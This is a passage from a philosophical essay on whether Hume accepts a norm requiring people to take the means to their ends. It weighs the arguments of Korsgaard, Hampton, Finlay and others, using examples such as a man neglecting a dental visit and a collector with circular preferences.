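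Korsgaard objects that Hume restricts what reason can conclude without defending the restriction. This is a good objection to the influence argument, but it is less than fair to Hume, because he defends the restriction with the representation argument. His opponents can reject that argument's definition of reason, however, and Korsgaard could repeat her objection there. The dispute would then be about the definition of reason, as she thinks it should be.

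The 1986 argument leaves a Humean entitled to the instrumental norm, but it raises the question of what gives the norm its authority. If rage or grief can keep a person from taking the means to an end, the norm can't simply describe what moves people. So an instrumentalist who demands that moralists explain the authority of their requirements has to explain the authority of the instrumental norm too.

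### Guidance and causal necessity

Korsgaard (1997) took up that question in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*. She observed that most philosophers think it uncontroversial that reason requires us to take the means to our ends, and that they argue about whether it requires anything more without saying what supports this requirement. By this time she also thought the internalism requirement too weak, because it concerns only whether a consideration can motivate a person. Mason quotes her as saying that the consideration must motivate the person "while also functioning as a requirement or a guide".

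In *The Myth of Egoism*, a lecture against the view that rationality consists in satisfying one's desires as fully as possible, Korsgaard (1999) uses an example to distinguish what people predictably do from what reason requires. We can reliably predict that people will be motivated to take the means to their ends. But if we could also reliably predict that people will cry and stamp their feet when criticized, nobody would infer that reason requires them to. So an account of what certain judgments cause people to do leaves out whatever makes some of these effects rational.

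The 1997 paper turns this thought into an argument about Hume. In Mason's outline it has two premises and two conclusions:

1. The rational necessity of doing an action guides a rational agent in deciding to do it.
2. For Hume, all necessity is causal necessity, the necessity with which an observer concludes that the effect will follow from the cause.
3. So on Hume's view no action can be rationally necessary.
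4. So on Hume's view there is no practical reason at all, not even reasoning from ends to means.

Suppose the man with the bad tooth does go to the dentist. Hume can say that his desire and belief caused him to go, and that a friend who knew of both would have expected it. For Hume, the necessity of his going lies in the friend's inference. Korsgaard thinks this leaves out the man's own part, which is that he goes because he sees that he must, given his end. Without this, on her view, he could predict his behavior as his friend does, but he could not act on a reason.

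She draws the same contrast for belief. A person may believe that P, that if P then Q, and that Q, without noticing any connection among the three. Even if the first two beliefs caused the third, he would not have inferred it unless he had put them together himself. She compares the difference between being caused to believe a conclusion and drawing it to the difference between falling off a cliff and jumping.

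The premise about Hume is slightly too strong. In the section of the *Treatise* where he traces causal necessity to the mind's habit of inference, he also says that the necessity by which two times two makes four lies in the understanding's comparison of ideas. But Korsgaard doesn't need the stronger claim. The arithmetical kind of necessity holds among ideas, and Hume denies that actions are ideas, so it could not make an action necessary either.

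Korsgaard's account of guidance is more open to dispute. Mason objects that it assumes practical reasoning can have authority only if it makes actions rationally necessary, which a Humean denies. On Elizabeth Radcliffe's reading, the authority comes from the approval or disapproval we feel when we consider a character from a general point of view. This would answer the example of stamping one's feet, because we approve of people who take sensible care of their affairs and don't approve of people who throw tantrums, however predictable both may be. A Humean can therefore distinguish a standard from a mere regularity without appealing to rational necessity. But this standard concerns good character, and Radcliffe agrees that breaking it is not irrational. Against Radcliffe's reading, Korsgaard's argument shows only that Hume's theory lacks practical reason as Kantians understand it.

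Mason also denies that Hume's agents have to watch themselves as spectators. Hume gives her some support, since he says that people feel a certain looseness while acting that an observer of the action doesn't find. He regards this feeling as an illusion, though, so it can't be the guidance that Korsgaard has in mind.

Korsgaard has since admitted that introspection cannot rule out the causal picture. In *How We Can Be Free* (2024), a paper on Kant's defense of morality, she observes that all we experience in ourselves is one thought following another, so our thoughts may follow a rational sequence without our having made them do so. To explain why this possibility makes no difference in practice, she imagines a woman who knows that a device in her brain has programmed everything she will think today. The woman decides to work, realizes that the device made her decide it, goes shopping in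 rebellion, and realizes that it made her do that too. Trying to outguess the device never helps her decide what to do, so she has to decide as if she were free.

This is a plausible claim about how someone must regard herself while deliberating, but it doesn't show that Hume has misdescribed what happens when she deliberates. He could agree that nobody makes a decision by predicting it and still hold that her desires and beliefs cause her decision. And if causation did exclude guidance, the same problem would arise for Hume's account of causal inference, since he also explains the beliefs we infer as effects of the mind's habits.

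### An end that nobody can fail to pursue

Korsgaard's second argument against reading Hume as an instrumentalist relies on the violation condition, that a principle is a norm only if it can be broken. She finds this condition in Kant, who says that imperatives apply to a will that does not always do something just because it would be good to do. An "ought" would not apply to a being that could not help doing what reason requires.

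Acting on a factual mistake does not in itself violate a norm about means and ends. In Korsgaard's example, someone adds dry vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar, believing it to be vodka. His action makes sense given what he believes. To violate the norm, he would have to know the means to his end and fail to take them.

On Korsgaard's reading, nobody in Hume's world can do this. Mason quotes the sentence on which her case rests: "Hume identifies a person's end with what he wants most", and the criterion of what he wants most "appears to be what he actually does". With the steps filled in, the argument runs:

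1. A person's end is whatever he wants most.
2. What he wants most is whatever his action shows him to want most, given his beliefs.
3. So whatever he does, he is pursuing his end by what he believes to be a means to it.
4. So nobody can have an end, believe that some means to it is necessary, and fail to take that means when the time comes.
5. A principle that nobody can break is not a norm.
6. So Hume cannot treat the instrumental principle as a norm.

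The man with the bad tooth stays at home, and since he has no false beliefs about dentists or oil of cloves, his staying shows that he wants to be at home more than he wants to save the tooth. Staying at home is then his end, and he has taken effective means to it. Saving the tooth is only something he would like. If we object that the example gave him no competing desire, the answer will be that this description of him must be wrong, because he stayed at home. If he stayed only because he was paralyzed or asleep, he hasn't failed to take a means that was open to him. Each attempt to describe a violation therefore either gives the man a different end or describes a case in which he doesn't act at all.

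Korsgaard uses a dental example in the 1999 lecture when she discusses principles that only describe how judgments affect the will. If the principle about means is of this kind, telling someone that he ought to see a dentist about his tooth means only that he would be motivated to go if he understood how the visit would contribute to his happiness. We use the same "ought" when we say that someone who left the office an hour ago ought to be home by now. If he isn't home, our prediction was wrong, but he hasn't broken a rule.

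Korsgaard believes that people really do violate the instrumental norm. Finlay reports her case of a woman who has resolved to overcome her fear of roller coasters but walks away in terror. On the view Korsgaard attributes to Hume, the woman must have wanted to avoid the ride more than she wanted to conquer her fear, so she did what served her end. Korsgaard would say that terror kept her from doing what she had willed. Both descriptions fit her behavior, so the example persuades only those who already think that she still wills the ride as she walks away. Korsgaard's 1986 list of disturbances is no better as evidence. Finlay points out that in four of the five ways they are supposed to make us irrational, they make us unaware of our reasons, and a person who is unaware of the means is like the man with the vinegar.

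So the argument depends on whether Hume's agents are as Korsgaard describes them. The inference from what a person does to what they want most can be read in two ways. Action may be evidence of which desire is strongest, as a rise in the mercury is evidence of heat. Or "the strongest desire" may just mean the one the person acts on. Korsgaard needs the second reading, because if action is only evidence, a person may occasionally want one thing most and do another.

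Hume's account of causation favors treating action as evidence of desire. He thinks that desires cause actions, and that we can always conceive of a cause without its usual effect. So a man could conceivably want to save his tooth more than anything else, know what to do, and not move. This would be astonishing, and Hume would look for a hidden cause, but it would involve no contradiction. Finlay's version of the violation condition requires only that a violation be logically possible, so Hume's psychology meets it. Millgram's description of the persimmon case as unusual but possible fits Hume's general principles better than Korsgaard's does.

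Korsgaard could reply by appealing to what Hume says about strength. Hume distinguishes strong passions from violent ones, and allows that a calm passion can prevail over a violent one. If a passion's strength is not a matter of how it feels, it may seem to be just the passion's power to prevail. But Hume doesn't say that a passion with this power must prevail on every occasion, and he doesn't define a person's end as the object of whichever passion prevails.

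Mason suggests a way for him to deny this. Hume could count some ends as more significant than others on grounds other than how strongly they are desired, such as the approval they win from a general point of view. A person might then have a more significant end and yet act on a stronger desire for something else. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* answers Korsgaard on behalf of modern Humeans by distinguishing a desire's strength as a standing disposition from the motivational force it exerts at a given moment. If momentary force determines what people do and standing strength determines what it is rational for them to do, people can act irrationally. The man at home might have a strong standing desire to keep his tooth that exerts hardly any force this morning, perhaps because the ache has stopped.

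Either distinction makes it possible to violate an instrumental norm, but the existence of a norm requires more than the possibility of violating it. People could fail to stamp their feet when criticized, for example, but that doesn't make stamping one's feet a requirement. A Humean who says that rationality depends on standing desires still has to explain why it is rational to act on them rather than on the desires of the moment. Hume's own arguments don't support such a rule. The violation argument therefore doesn't rule out an instrumental norm in Hume, but the replies to it don't establish one.

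The same condition is a problem for Korsgaard, as Finlay argues. Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the necessary means, insofar as reason governs his actions, and that this follows from the concept of willing. Willing an end is setting oneself to bring it about, and bringing it about involves using means. It can then seem that a person who doesn't take the means never willed the end, and that the Kantian norm is therefore as impossible to violate as the Humean one.

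Korsgaard answers that a principle can be constitutive of an activity even if not everyone who attempts the activity conforms to it. She compares the principles of English grammar, which describe what people do insofar as they are speaking English and also govern how they should do it. Someone who muddles his verbs is still trying to speak English, but is speaking it badly. In the 2024 paper she says that the principle about means is constitutive of volition, and that not every attempt at volition meets its standards. This answer is reasonable, but it weakens her case against Hume. If there can be defective willing, a Humean may ask why there can't be defective wanting, in which a person really wants to keep his tooth but the desire doesn't do what such desires normally do. Korsgaard would have to say that wanting is not an activity and so has no standards to fall short of. She would then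 be relying again on her claim that Hume's agents are passive, which the violation argument had not seemed to require.

### Norms about means and norms about ends

A further argument in the 1997 paper would tell against instrumentalists even if people could fail to take the means to their ends. Korsgaard concludes in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that the instrumental principle can't stand alone, and that it is incoherent to treat it as the only requirement of practical reason. The argument, which Mason reports in a form directed at Hume, is roughly this:

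1. Suppose that the instrumental norm is the only norm of practical reason.
2. Then wanting something is not a reason to pursue it, and to call something a person's end is to say at most that he is going to pursue it.
3. The norm must then say that if you are going to pursue an end, you have a reason to take the means.
4. But a fact about what you are going to do can't by itself give you a reason to do anything.
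5. So there is no requirement to take the means unless there are also norms that support ends.

If the man with the bad tooth asks why he ought to see the dentist, the answer is that it will save his tooth. If he then asks why he should save it, an instrumentalist can reply only that saving it is his goal. Korsgaard thinks this reply makes the original advice empty. The visit was supposed to matter because of the tooth, but for the instrumentalist nothing counts in favor of saving the tooth except that he is disposed to try.

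The second step has some support from people who are not Kantians, since few philosophers believe that every desire creates a requirement. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, agrees that we aren't genuinely required to take the means to ends we merely happen to desire. He says this encourages a "moralizing tendency" in thinking about instrumental reason. But the point about mere desire doesn't by itself show that the norm applies only to worthwhile ends. It may show only that the person has to have decided on the end. A man who has decided to count the blades of grass on his lawn has done more than daydream about it, however pointless the project is.

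Mason's version supports the fourth step with Hume's own view that normative conclusions don't follow from facts, but this support is weak. When someone says that people ought to keep their promises, the "ought" comes from a principle, and the fact that a promise was made only shows that the principle applies. A norm about means could likewise apply to people because of facts about their ends. Hume's view is a problem for the different project of deriving the norm itself from facts about what people generally do.

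Korsgaard's deeper reason for the step is that she thinks the principle passes reasons from ends to means, so an end that nothing supports gives you no reason to take the means. Kong (2012), in *The Normative Source of Kantian Hypothetical Imperatives*, quotes her as saying that for the principle to give you a reason, you must take the act of your own will to be "normative for you", and that willing an end "in a sense makes it good".

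The instrumental norm, as defined here, forbids intending an end without taking the means. A person can also comply by giving up the end, so the norm doesn't imply that there is a reason to take the means. A would-be poisoner may have no reason to buy poison and still be incoherent if he remains set on the murder without buying any. Finlay counts Korsgaard among the philosophers who give the norm this either-or form. If that is the norm in question, her argument shows that an instrumentalist can't explain why anyone has a reason to go to the dentist. It leaves open whether he can call a man incoherent for intending to save his tooth but refusing to go.

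Kong objects to the argument from within Kant's philosophy. She takes Korsgaard to be worried about cases like G. A. Cohen's, in which a Mafioso adopts the end of killing someone and thereby seems committed to carrying out the means. If willing an end involves willing a law for everyone, he would have to abandon the end. Kong thinks this solution makes it hard to preserve Kant's distinction between imperatives that follow from the concept of willing an end and the moral imperative, which does not. She also thinks it makes it harder to criticize the clever pursuit of ends from an independent moral standpoint. On her own account, norms about means rest on standards of efficacy and of good theoretical thinking, independently of the categorical imperative. The either-or norm already answers much of the worry about the Mafioso because he, like the poisoner, can satisfy it by giving up his end.

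Korsgaard's 2024 paper restates the connection between means and ends more carefully. She distinguishes particular hypothetical imperatives, such as the imperative to exercise if one wills to be healthy, from the general principle that we must take the means to the ends we will. She argues that the general principle binds every rational being, whatever that being wants, and so isn't itself hypothetical. She also says that it comes from the nature of willing rather than from any prior principle about which ends to have, because to will something is to act as its cause, and means are the causes available to us. She traces the categorical imperative to the same source. On her view, conforming to the general principle makes our actions effective, and conforming to the categorical imperative makes their effects our own doing.

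She had already traced both kinds of requirement to a common source in 1997, so this isn't a reversal, but it does make clear that the norm about means doesn't follow from a norm about ends. She still holds that reasons for particular actions depend on reasons for ends. Someone who has no reason to will an end has no reason to take the means to it, and a reason to take the means holds only if both end and means are morally permissible. A duty to stay healthy would give a person a reason to exercise even if he had no desire for health. If someone wants health but hasn't made it his aim, his desire so far only prompts him to consider exercise.

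Much of Korsgaard's paper is a criticism of Kant that applies at least as well to Hume. Kant thought he had to explain how morality could move us, but not how we could be moved to take the means to our ends, because he supposed the desire for the end supplied the motive. Korsgaard replies that desiring an end can cause someone to desire the means, but that this doesn't explain how he has a reason to take them. In the *Treatise*, Hume says only that desires spread to the causes of their objects. If Korsgaard is right, Kant didn't notice that he had given the instrumental norm no more foundation than Hume did.

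The paper also shows that a modest norm about ends might be enough. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant's later theory, people will every end on a principle of either duty or self-love. An inclination is never itself a reason, but the fact that satisfying it would make a person happy can be one. Korsgaard finds Kant's view of inclinations as mere personal tastes inadequate, but on his theory saving a tooth needs no moral backing. The man has a reason to see the dentist if keeping his tooth would make him happier and he has set himself to keep it. Hume can't supply either part of this in the form that Korsgaard needs. He defines the will as an impression, which is not a commitment that could bind anyone to the means, and he denies that it is contrary to reason to prefer even one's own acknowledged lesser good to the greater.

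## Does Hume find any error in choosing one's own lesser good?

At *Treatise* 2.3.3.6, Hume says it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own total ruin to spare a stranger the least uneasiness. Someone with either preference might still believe he was choosing what was better. In Hume's third and last example, the person knows that what he prefers is worse for him, but Hume says that choosing "my own acknowledg'd lesser good" over the greater is no more contrary to reason than the other two preferences.

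Jean Hampton, in *Does Hume Have an Instrumental Conception of Practical Reason?* (1995), read this sentence as a direct denial that neglecting the means to one's ends is irrational. The sentence would be important evidence if she were right. Finlay thinks Hume's principles entail the denial, but he knows of no place where Hume states it, and he thinks Hampton misread this sentence.

### Greater goods and means

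According to Finlay, Hampton takes a person's "greater good" to be the means to the end he prefers, and takes "interest", a few paragraphs later, to be his end. Suppose a man would rather save his tooth than spend the afternoon in his garden, and knows that only the dentist can save it. On Hampton's reading, the visit is his greater good because it leads to what he prefers. If he stays in the garden, he neglects the means to his end. Finlay objects that this reading makes Hume contradict himself about whether people can fail to take the means to their ends. Presumably it conflicts with 2.3.3.7, where Hume says that our passions yield to reason as soon as we see that a means is insufficient.

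The sentence reads more naturally as a comparison of two goods, neither of which is a means to the other. Hume adds that a trivial good may produce a stronger desire than "the greatest and most valuable enjoyment". He ranks goods by the enjoyment they give and desires by their strength, and holds that the two rankings can differ. The man in the garden may expect more enjoyment from years with a sound tooth than from one afternoon among his roses, and still want the afternoon more. If so, he gets what he wants more by staying at home, and he has not neglected the means to anything he is set on. The man in the original example, by contrast, has no competing desire and still does nothing.

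Hume's use of "interest" supports the same conclusion. At 2.3.3.10 he observes that "Men often act knowingly against their interest", and infers that the view of the greatest possible good does not always influence them. This follows directly if a person's interest is his good, but Hume would need another premise if "interest" meant whatever end the person had adopted.

Hume also compares the lesser-good case to seeing "one pound weight raise up a hundred by the advantage of its situation". A one-pound weight can do this on a lever if it hangs far enough from the pivot. Hume says it is no more extraordinary for a small good, in favorable circumstances, to produce a stronger desire than a large one. He is explaining how the preference arises, and his explanation doesn't depend on whether anyone took the means to an end.

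Hampton drew a distinction that counts against her own reading. Persu, in *Instrumentelle Rationalität und Skeptizismus*, quotes her as saying that some imprudent actions are instrumentally rational because they satisfy short-term goals. Following Korsgaard, Persu likewise separates the instrumental principle from a principle of prudence, which people break when they harm their overall welfare to satisfy a present wish. By this standard, the man in the garden is imprudent but not instrumentally irrational.

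Hampton has a better case than the one Finlay criticizes. Among the calm passions, Hume lists "the general appetite to good, and aversion to evil, consider'd merely as such". Anyone with this appetite wants his own greater good, and saving the tooth would serve that desire. Hampton could therefore argue that the man in the garden neglects the means to one of his ends. But the man is not set on saving the tooth, and the instrumental norm doesn't require people to act on every desire that loses to a stronger one.

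An instrumentalist can accept Hume's sentence. If rational action consists in satisfying one's strongest desire, the man ought to stay in the garden, since Hume supposes that he has "a more ardent affection" for the lesser good. Only an instrumentalist who also demanded prudence would have to disagree. Hampton therefore can't use the sentence as evidence, but her conclusion still follows from Hume's argument that passions and actions can't be contrary to reason.

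### Hypothetical and categorical requirements

Hampton has a wider argument that does not depend on the lesser-good sentence. In Persu's summary, she defines an instrumental theory by three theses: an action is rational if the agent reasonably believes it will further an end; instrumental rationality involves using the best means available to the agent at the time; and no end is rational or irrational in itself. Hume's remark that reason is the slave of the passions seems to fit the thesis about ends, and Hampton grants that he lets reason calculate means. She thinks he rejects the claim that furthering an end makes an action rational, because on his view these calculations have no authority over what anyone does.

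The instrumental theory appeals to naturalists, who hold that whatever exists belongs to the world that science describes. A requirement to be honest whatever one wants seems to need an authority that no science could discover. A requirement to see the dentist if one wants to save a tooth seems to need only a desire and a fact about causes. J. L. Mackie, whom Persu quotes, wrote that in such cases "the oughtness is contingent upon the desire". Hampton thinks this is a mistake. With the steps filled in, her argument runs:

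1. A person may want an end and have no desire to take the means.
2. The instrumental norm still applies to him, since otherwise it could not convict him of irrationality.
3. So the norm's authority does not consist in a desire to take the means.
4. It does not consist in the desire for the end either, because an "ought" that depends on a desire is "still not the same as a desire", as she puts it in a passage that Finlay quotes.
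5. So a hypothetical requirement has the same kind of authority as a categorical one, which binds people whatever they want.
6. So a naturalist who rejects that authority in morality must reject it here too.

One could object that everybody has a general desire to take the means to their ends, perhaps because of evolution. Finlay replies that people might have lacked this desire, and the requirement is not supposed to depend on their having it. If the man with the bad tooth lacks both this general desire and the desire to visit the dentist, the norm does not apply to him, even though he is the sort of person it is meant to criticize.

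Hampton is right that Mackie's remark explains too little. A library's rule that borrowers must return their books applies only to borrowers, but a borrower can't escape it by not wanting to return his book, and his having borrowed it doesn't explain why the library's rules bind him. Similarly, the man's desire for his tooth explains why the norm applies to him rather than to someone else, but not why it has authority.

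Even if reason requires people to take the means to their ends, it doesn't follow that reason also tells them which ends to have. There can be a rule about borrowed books without a rule about which books to borrow. Korsgaard, however, makes the norm about means depend on norms about ends, and Finlay reads Hampton as making a similar claim. Finlay accepts the connection but argues the other way, concluding that there is no instrumental norm because there are no further norms. A naturalist who wants to keep the instrumental norm could answer that the rule against believing contradictions doesn't depend on desire either, so a rule about means faces no special objection for being independent of desire.

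In a passage that Kong quotes, Hampton says Hume understood "better than many contemporary proponents of instrumental reason" that even this modest theory contains a kind of normativity that naturalists can't explain. She connects this with his remark that writers on morals pass from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. Kong replies that the vocabulary of hypothetical imperatives comes from Kant, and that Hume aimed his remark at rationalists who claimed to demonstrate moral truths. Kong also agrees with Alasdair MacIntyre that "deduction" in Hume covers inferences from experience, so Hume was asking how people get from facts to obligations, not denying that they can.

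Even if Kong is wrong about "is" and "ought", there is little evidence that Hume reasoned as Hampton suggests. In the passages on reason and action, he argues from what passions are and what reason does, not from the claim that nature has no room for authoritative requirements. Hampton writes only that Hume "implicitly understood" the problem. Her argument seriously challenges later naturalists who keep the instrumental norm while rejecting categorical ones, but Hume seems to have reached his conclusion for different reasons.

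### The account of justice

If Hume rejects the instrumental norm, he must not rely on it elsewhere. Hampton thinks he relies on it when he explains how people come to respect property. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, Hume argues that possessions are scarce and easy to take, that benevolence to strangers is too weak to restrain the love of gain, and that no other passion is both strong enough and suitably directed to do so. The love of gain must therefore restrain itself by changing direction. Hume says that this change "must necessarily take place upon the least reflection", since people acquire far more by preserving society than by plundering one another.

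Hampton suspects that "must" here means "ought". As Kong quotes her, Hume "slips" because we normally understand reason as having authority over action when it supplies accurate information about causes. Her suspicion is understandable, since Hume treats it as inevitable that people who have an end and learn the means to it will take those means. If information about means has no authority, it is natural to ask why he is so confident.

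But the context makes a causal reading much more likely. Hume begins the section by separating two questions, how people established the rules of justice and why we attach moral beauty to observing them. He is still answering the first question when he writes the disputed sentence. In the next paragraph he concludes that it is "utterly impossible for men to remain any considerable time" in a savage condition without property. This conclusion requires a premise about what people will do. A premise that they ought to redirect their greed would not be enough, since they may fail to do so.

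His account of the process is also causal, since at every step a belief about consequences redirects a desire that people already have. Each person sees that he benefits from leaving others' goods alone if they do the same for him, and when this sense of common interest is known to all, it "produces a suitable resolution and behaviour". Two men rowing a boat coordinate in this way without promising each other anything. Hume says the restraint opposes only the "heedless and impetuous movement" of the passions, and that people could never have accepted it if it opposed the passions themselves.

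The only evaluative phrase in the paragraph is "the degrees of men's sagacity or folly". Hume says only these matter for the origin of society, not whether human nature is good or wicked. A foolish person here is one who doesn't see what his interest requires. He has failed to discover a fact about causes, and Hume always allowed that reason could correct this kind of failure.

So Hampton's charge of inconsistency fails, but the passage's psychology is too optimistic. If greed must change direction upon the least reflection, nobody who has reflected would steal. Hume returns to this difficulty some pages later.

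### Calm passions and near goods

In *Of the origin of government*, Hume asks how disorder can arise in society when everyone cares about his own interest and almost everyone can see that this interest depends on justice. He answers that people's concern for a thing depends less on its real value than on how it appears to them. Things near us in space or time strike the imagination with more force. A person may be "fully convinc'd" that a distant object is better and still be unable to regulate his actions by this judgment.

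This specifies the "certain circumstances" that Hume had said, in the lesser-good passage, strengthen the desire for a trivial good. It also fits his distinction between calm and violent passions. Calm passions, such as kindness to children and the general appetite to good, cause so little disturbance that people mistake them for reason. Violent passions are felt as agitation, as when an injury makes a person want revenge or an imminent danger frightens him. Hume criticizes philosophers who claim that only one kind determines the will. When the two conflict, either may prevail, depending on the person's character and present mood. He calls the tendency of the calm passions to prevail "strength of mind" and counts it a virtue.

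On this account, someone who chooses his lesser good has conflicting passions. His appetite for the greater good is calm and has a distant object, while the desire that prevails is more vivid and has an object close at hand.

Hume's most detailed example concerns a choice that is a year away. When he considers it in advance, he always resolves to prefer the greater good, whether it will then be near or remote, because at this distance the difference in timing does not affect him. As the day approaches, Hume writes, "A new inclination to the present good springs up", and he finds it hard to keep to his resolution. He may regret this weakness and try to cure it by reflection, the advice of friends and repeated resolutions. When these fail, he may gladly accept some outside restraint.

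Suppose the man with the garden resolves in June to see the dentist the following June, on the only day when the tooth can still be saved. When the day comes the roses are out, and he stays at home. At least three descriptions fit what he did. He may have given up on saving the tooth, in which case he has complied with the instrumental norm, since it allows a person to drop an end. Or he may still want to keep the tooth but no longer intend to, because he wants the afternoon more. Then he has acted on one of two conflicting desires, which the norm also allows. He breaks the norm only if he is still resolved to save the tooth, still believes that this is the only day it can be saved, and doesn't go.

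Hume's wording fits a change of mind better than a breach of an instrumental norm. He speaks of a new inclination and of a "first purpose and resolution" that is hard to adhere to, which suggests that the person abandons the purpose. The judgment that people fail to act on is that one object excels another, not that some action is necessary for an end they still intend to reach. The remark about repeated resolutions that prove ineffectual comes closest to describing a breach, since someone might go on resolving to do a thing while failing to do it. But Hume doesn't say whether the resolution survives until the moment of action, and he would give the same explanation if the person had simply changed his mind.

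In the same section, Hume writes that "Whoever chuses the means, chuses also the end". This resembles the instrumental norm but reverses its direction, since the norm, like Kant's principle that whoever wills the end wills the means, goes from the end to the means. Hume uses the sentence to state the objection that if people could never prefer a remote good to a near one, they would never consent to a government that forced them to do so, because choosing the government would be choosing what it brings about. He answers that people can prefer the remote good while both goods are still far away. They therefore set up magistrates who have an immediate interest in enforcing justice, which makes it easier for them to do later what they now want to do. Hume explains why they take this means to their end entirely by what they want while both goods are distant.

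Yet he criticizes the weakness that makes government necessary. He calls it an infirmity and a "narrowness of soul", and says that no quality in human nature "causes more fatal errors in our conduct", even though he holds that conduct can't be true or false. The errors can't all be mistakes of fact, since the people he describes may be convinced that the remote object is better. He seems to mean that they do badly relative to the value of what they gave up, and that they would say so themselves from a distance. But he says that the settled preference we have from a distance is reason only "in an improper sense". So Hume does consider choosing the lesser good a ruinous error, but not one that is contrary to reason in the strict sense.

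This is an odd position for an instrumentalist. The man in the garden takes perfectly effective means to what he most wants at the time, so instrumentalists cannot criticize him unless they add a rule of prudence. Yet Hume finds much to criticize in how the man weighs one good against another, which instrumentalists usually place beyond criticism.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Decision theory, the mathematical theory of choice that economists use, contains a norm that may seem to avoid both problems. It requires only that people's preferences be consistent, not that they pursue their greater good or want anything in particular. One condition is transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Without some such condition, the advice to satisfy one's preferences as fully as possible can make no sense. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no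 numbers can represent how much they want each, because the number for A would have to be greater than itself.

Sugden (2006), in *Hume's Non-Instrumental and Non-Propositional Decision Theory*, argues that Hume's theory of choice contains no such requirement. On his reading, Hume denies that actions can be rational at all, whereas philosophers and economists often take Hume to hold that a choice is rational if it maximally satisfies the agent's desires, given her beliefs. For Hume, desires are primitive psychological motivations without propositional content; that is, they do not represent anything as being the case. Criteria of rational consistency apply to propositions, so they do not apply to desires. Sugden regards the theory as a complete and coherent account of action that fits recent work in experimental psychology and behavioral economics.

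Philosophers who think that desires have propositional content will reject Sugden's premise, but even if they are right, it doesn't follow that preferences must be transitive. A man may want to spend the afternoon in his garden and also want to spend it having his tooth saved. He can't satisfy both desires, but nobody thinks him irrational for having them. So consistency among preferences must be different from consistency among the contents of desires, and Sugden's conclusion is easier to defend than his premise.

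A defender of transitivity could say that to prefer A to B is to judge that A is better. Betterness seems to be transitive, so a person with circular preferences would hold three judgments that can't all be true, which Hume could recognize as a mistake. But Hume rules out this account of preference when he says that someone can acknowledge which good is greater and prefer the lesser. That sentence isn't directly about means and ends, but it blocks this defense of transitivity. A person might rank A, B and C correctly by the enjoyment they would give and still have circular preferences. Hume's psychology suggests how this could happen. If the strength of a desire depends on the light in which its object appears, an option may appear in a different light depending on which other option it is paired with.

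The usual argument against circular preferences is that they cost money. Suppose A, B and C are three paintings. An agent owns A and has 10 units of money. He prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in each case he will pay 1 unit to exchange the painting he has for the one he prefers. A dealer makes him three offers in turn:

| Exchange | Agent gives | Agent receives | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
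| Start | Nothing | Nothing; he owns A | 10 |
| 1 | A and 1 unit | C | 9 |
| 2 | C and 1 unit | B | 8 |
| 3 | B and 1 unit | A | 7 |

After one cycle he has the painting he started with and is 3 units poorer. If his preferences stay the same and the dealer keeps trading, his money will run out during the fourth cycle.

Hume could easily find an error if the agent were confused. The agent might have forgotten that he used to own A, or he might believe that the dealer will stop after the first exchange. He would then be acting on a false belief about a matter of fact, like someone who chooses the wrong means because he is mistaken about causes. Correcting the belief might be enough to stop the trading.

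Now suppose the collector makes no such mistake and knows where the three exchanges will lead. Each exchange is an effective means of getting a painting he wants more than the one he has, at a price he is willing to pay. If he had wanted C only as a step toward becoming richer, Hume would expect the desire to disappear once the collector saw that the exchange would make him poorer. But he wants C for itself, and learning about the later offers doesn't make it any less attractive. He also need not break the instrumental norm by trading, unless he intends to keep all his money, since refusing to trade is a necessary means to that end. Circular preferences and neglect of means are different failings, because the collector can take the necessary means to everything he sets out to get, and the man with the bad tooth need not have circular preferences.

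The remaining complaint is that the agent does badly by his own standards, since he would presumably rather have A and 10 units than A and 7. But A and 7 is his own acknowledged lesser good, reached in three steps instead of one, and Hume has already said that preferring it is not contrary to reason. One could argue that the agent contradicts himself because preferring A to B, B to C and C to A implies preferring A to itself, but that inference assumes transitivity, which is the requirement in dispute.

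Hume could still tell the agent that he will be ruined if he goes on. Hume would count this as a discovery about causes and effects, and it will move the agent if he cares enough about his money. He may then refuse the next offer or ask a friend to hold his purse, just as people in Hume's account of government submit to restraints that they want while temptation is still distant. If he doesn't care about the money, the argument from cost gives him no reason to change his preferences, and decision theorists would need another argument to show that he is irrational.

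## Can Hume fault a person who ignores the means without calling that person irrational?

Hume has a standard for judging people that doesn't come from reason, so he can call a preference for near goods a "narrowness of soul" without calling it contrary to reason. Several readers think a person who neglects the means to an end falls short of this standard, though skeptics deny that Hume has any standard such a person violates. The readers who find one in Hume disagree about whether to call it practical reason, and it is also unclear how closely it matches the instrumental norm.

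### The general point of view

Hume's standard applies to qualities of mind, and to actions only as signs of lasting qualities in the person acting. He never settled on one definition of virtue, as Hazlett (2023) notes, but in the second *Enquiry* he defines it as any action or quality of the mind that gives a spectator a "pleasing sentiment of approbation", and vice as the opposite. This definition leaves open which spectator counts, and spectators differ. For example, a man's recklessness may alarm his friends but delight his heir.

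The approval comes from sympathy. A spectator thinks of how a quality affects people, and the thought becomes lively enough to please or trouble him. But sympathy is stronger toward people who are near us, related to us or like us, and our moral judgments don't vary in the same way. In Hume's example, a diligent servant may win more affection from us than Marcus Brutus does in the history books, but we don't therefore call the servant more praiseworthy. Radcliffe (1997), in *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument*, explains that on Hume's view we treat a sympathetic feeling as a guide to morality only when we have it from a "general" point of view, which other people can share. The spectator sets aside his own interest and position, and considers how the quality affects the person who has it and the people that person deals with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*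 explains that reason helps by discovering the facts, including how a trait affects a society over time.

Hume thinks that from the general point of view we approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable to others or to their possessor. The qualities useful to their possessor include most of the habits that help people reach their ends, such as prudence, industry, enterprise and dexterity. Hume describes a man who isn't remarkable for his social qualities but whose skill in business has got him out of the greatest difficulties. A stranger gains nothing from this man's success but esteems him anyway, because through sympathy the stranger takes some pleasure in anyone's happiness. Hume treats the opposite qualities as vices for the same reason. He says irresolution, like extravagance, is vicious "merely because" it ruins us and unfits us for action.

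### Which fault does the man at home have?

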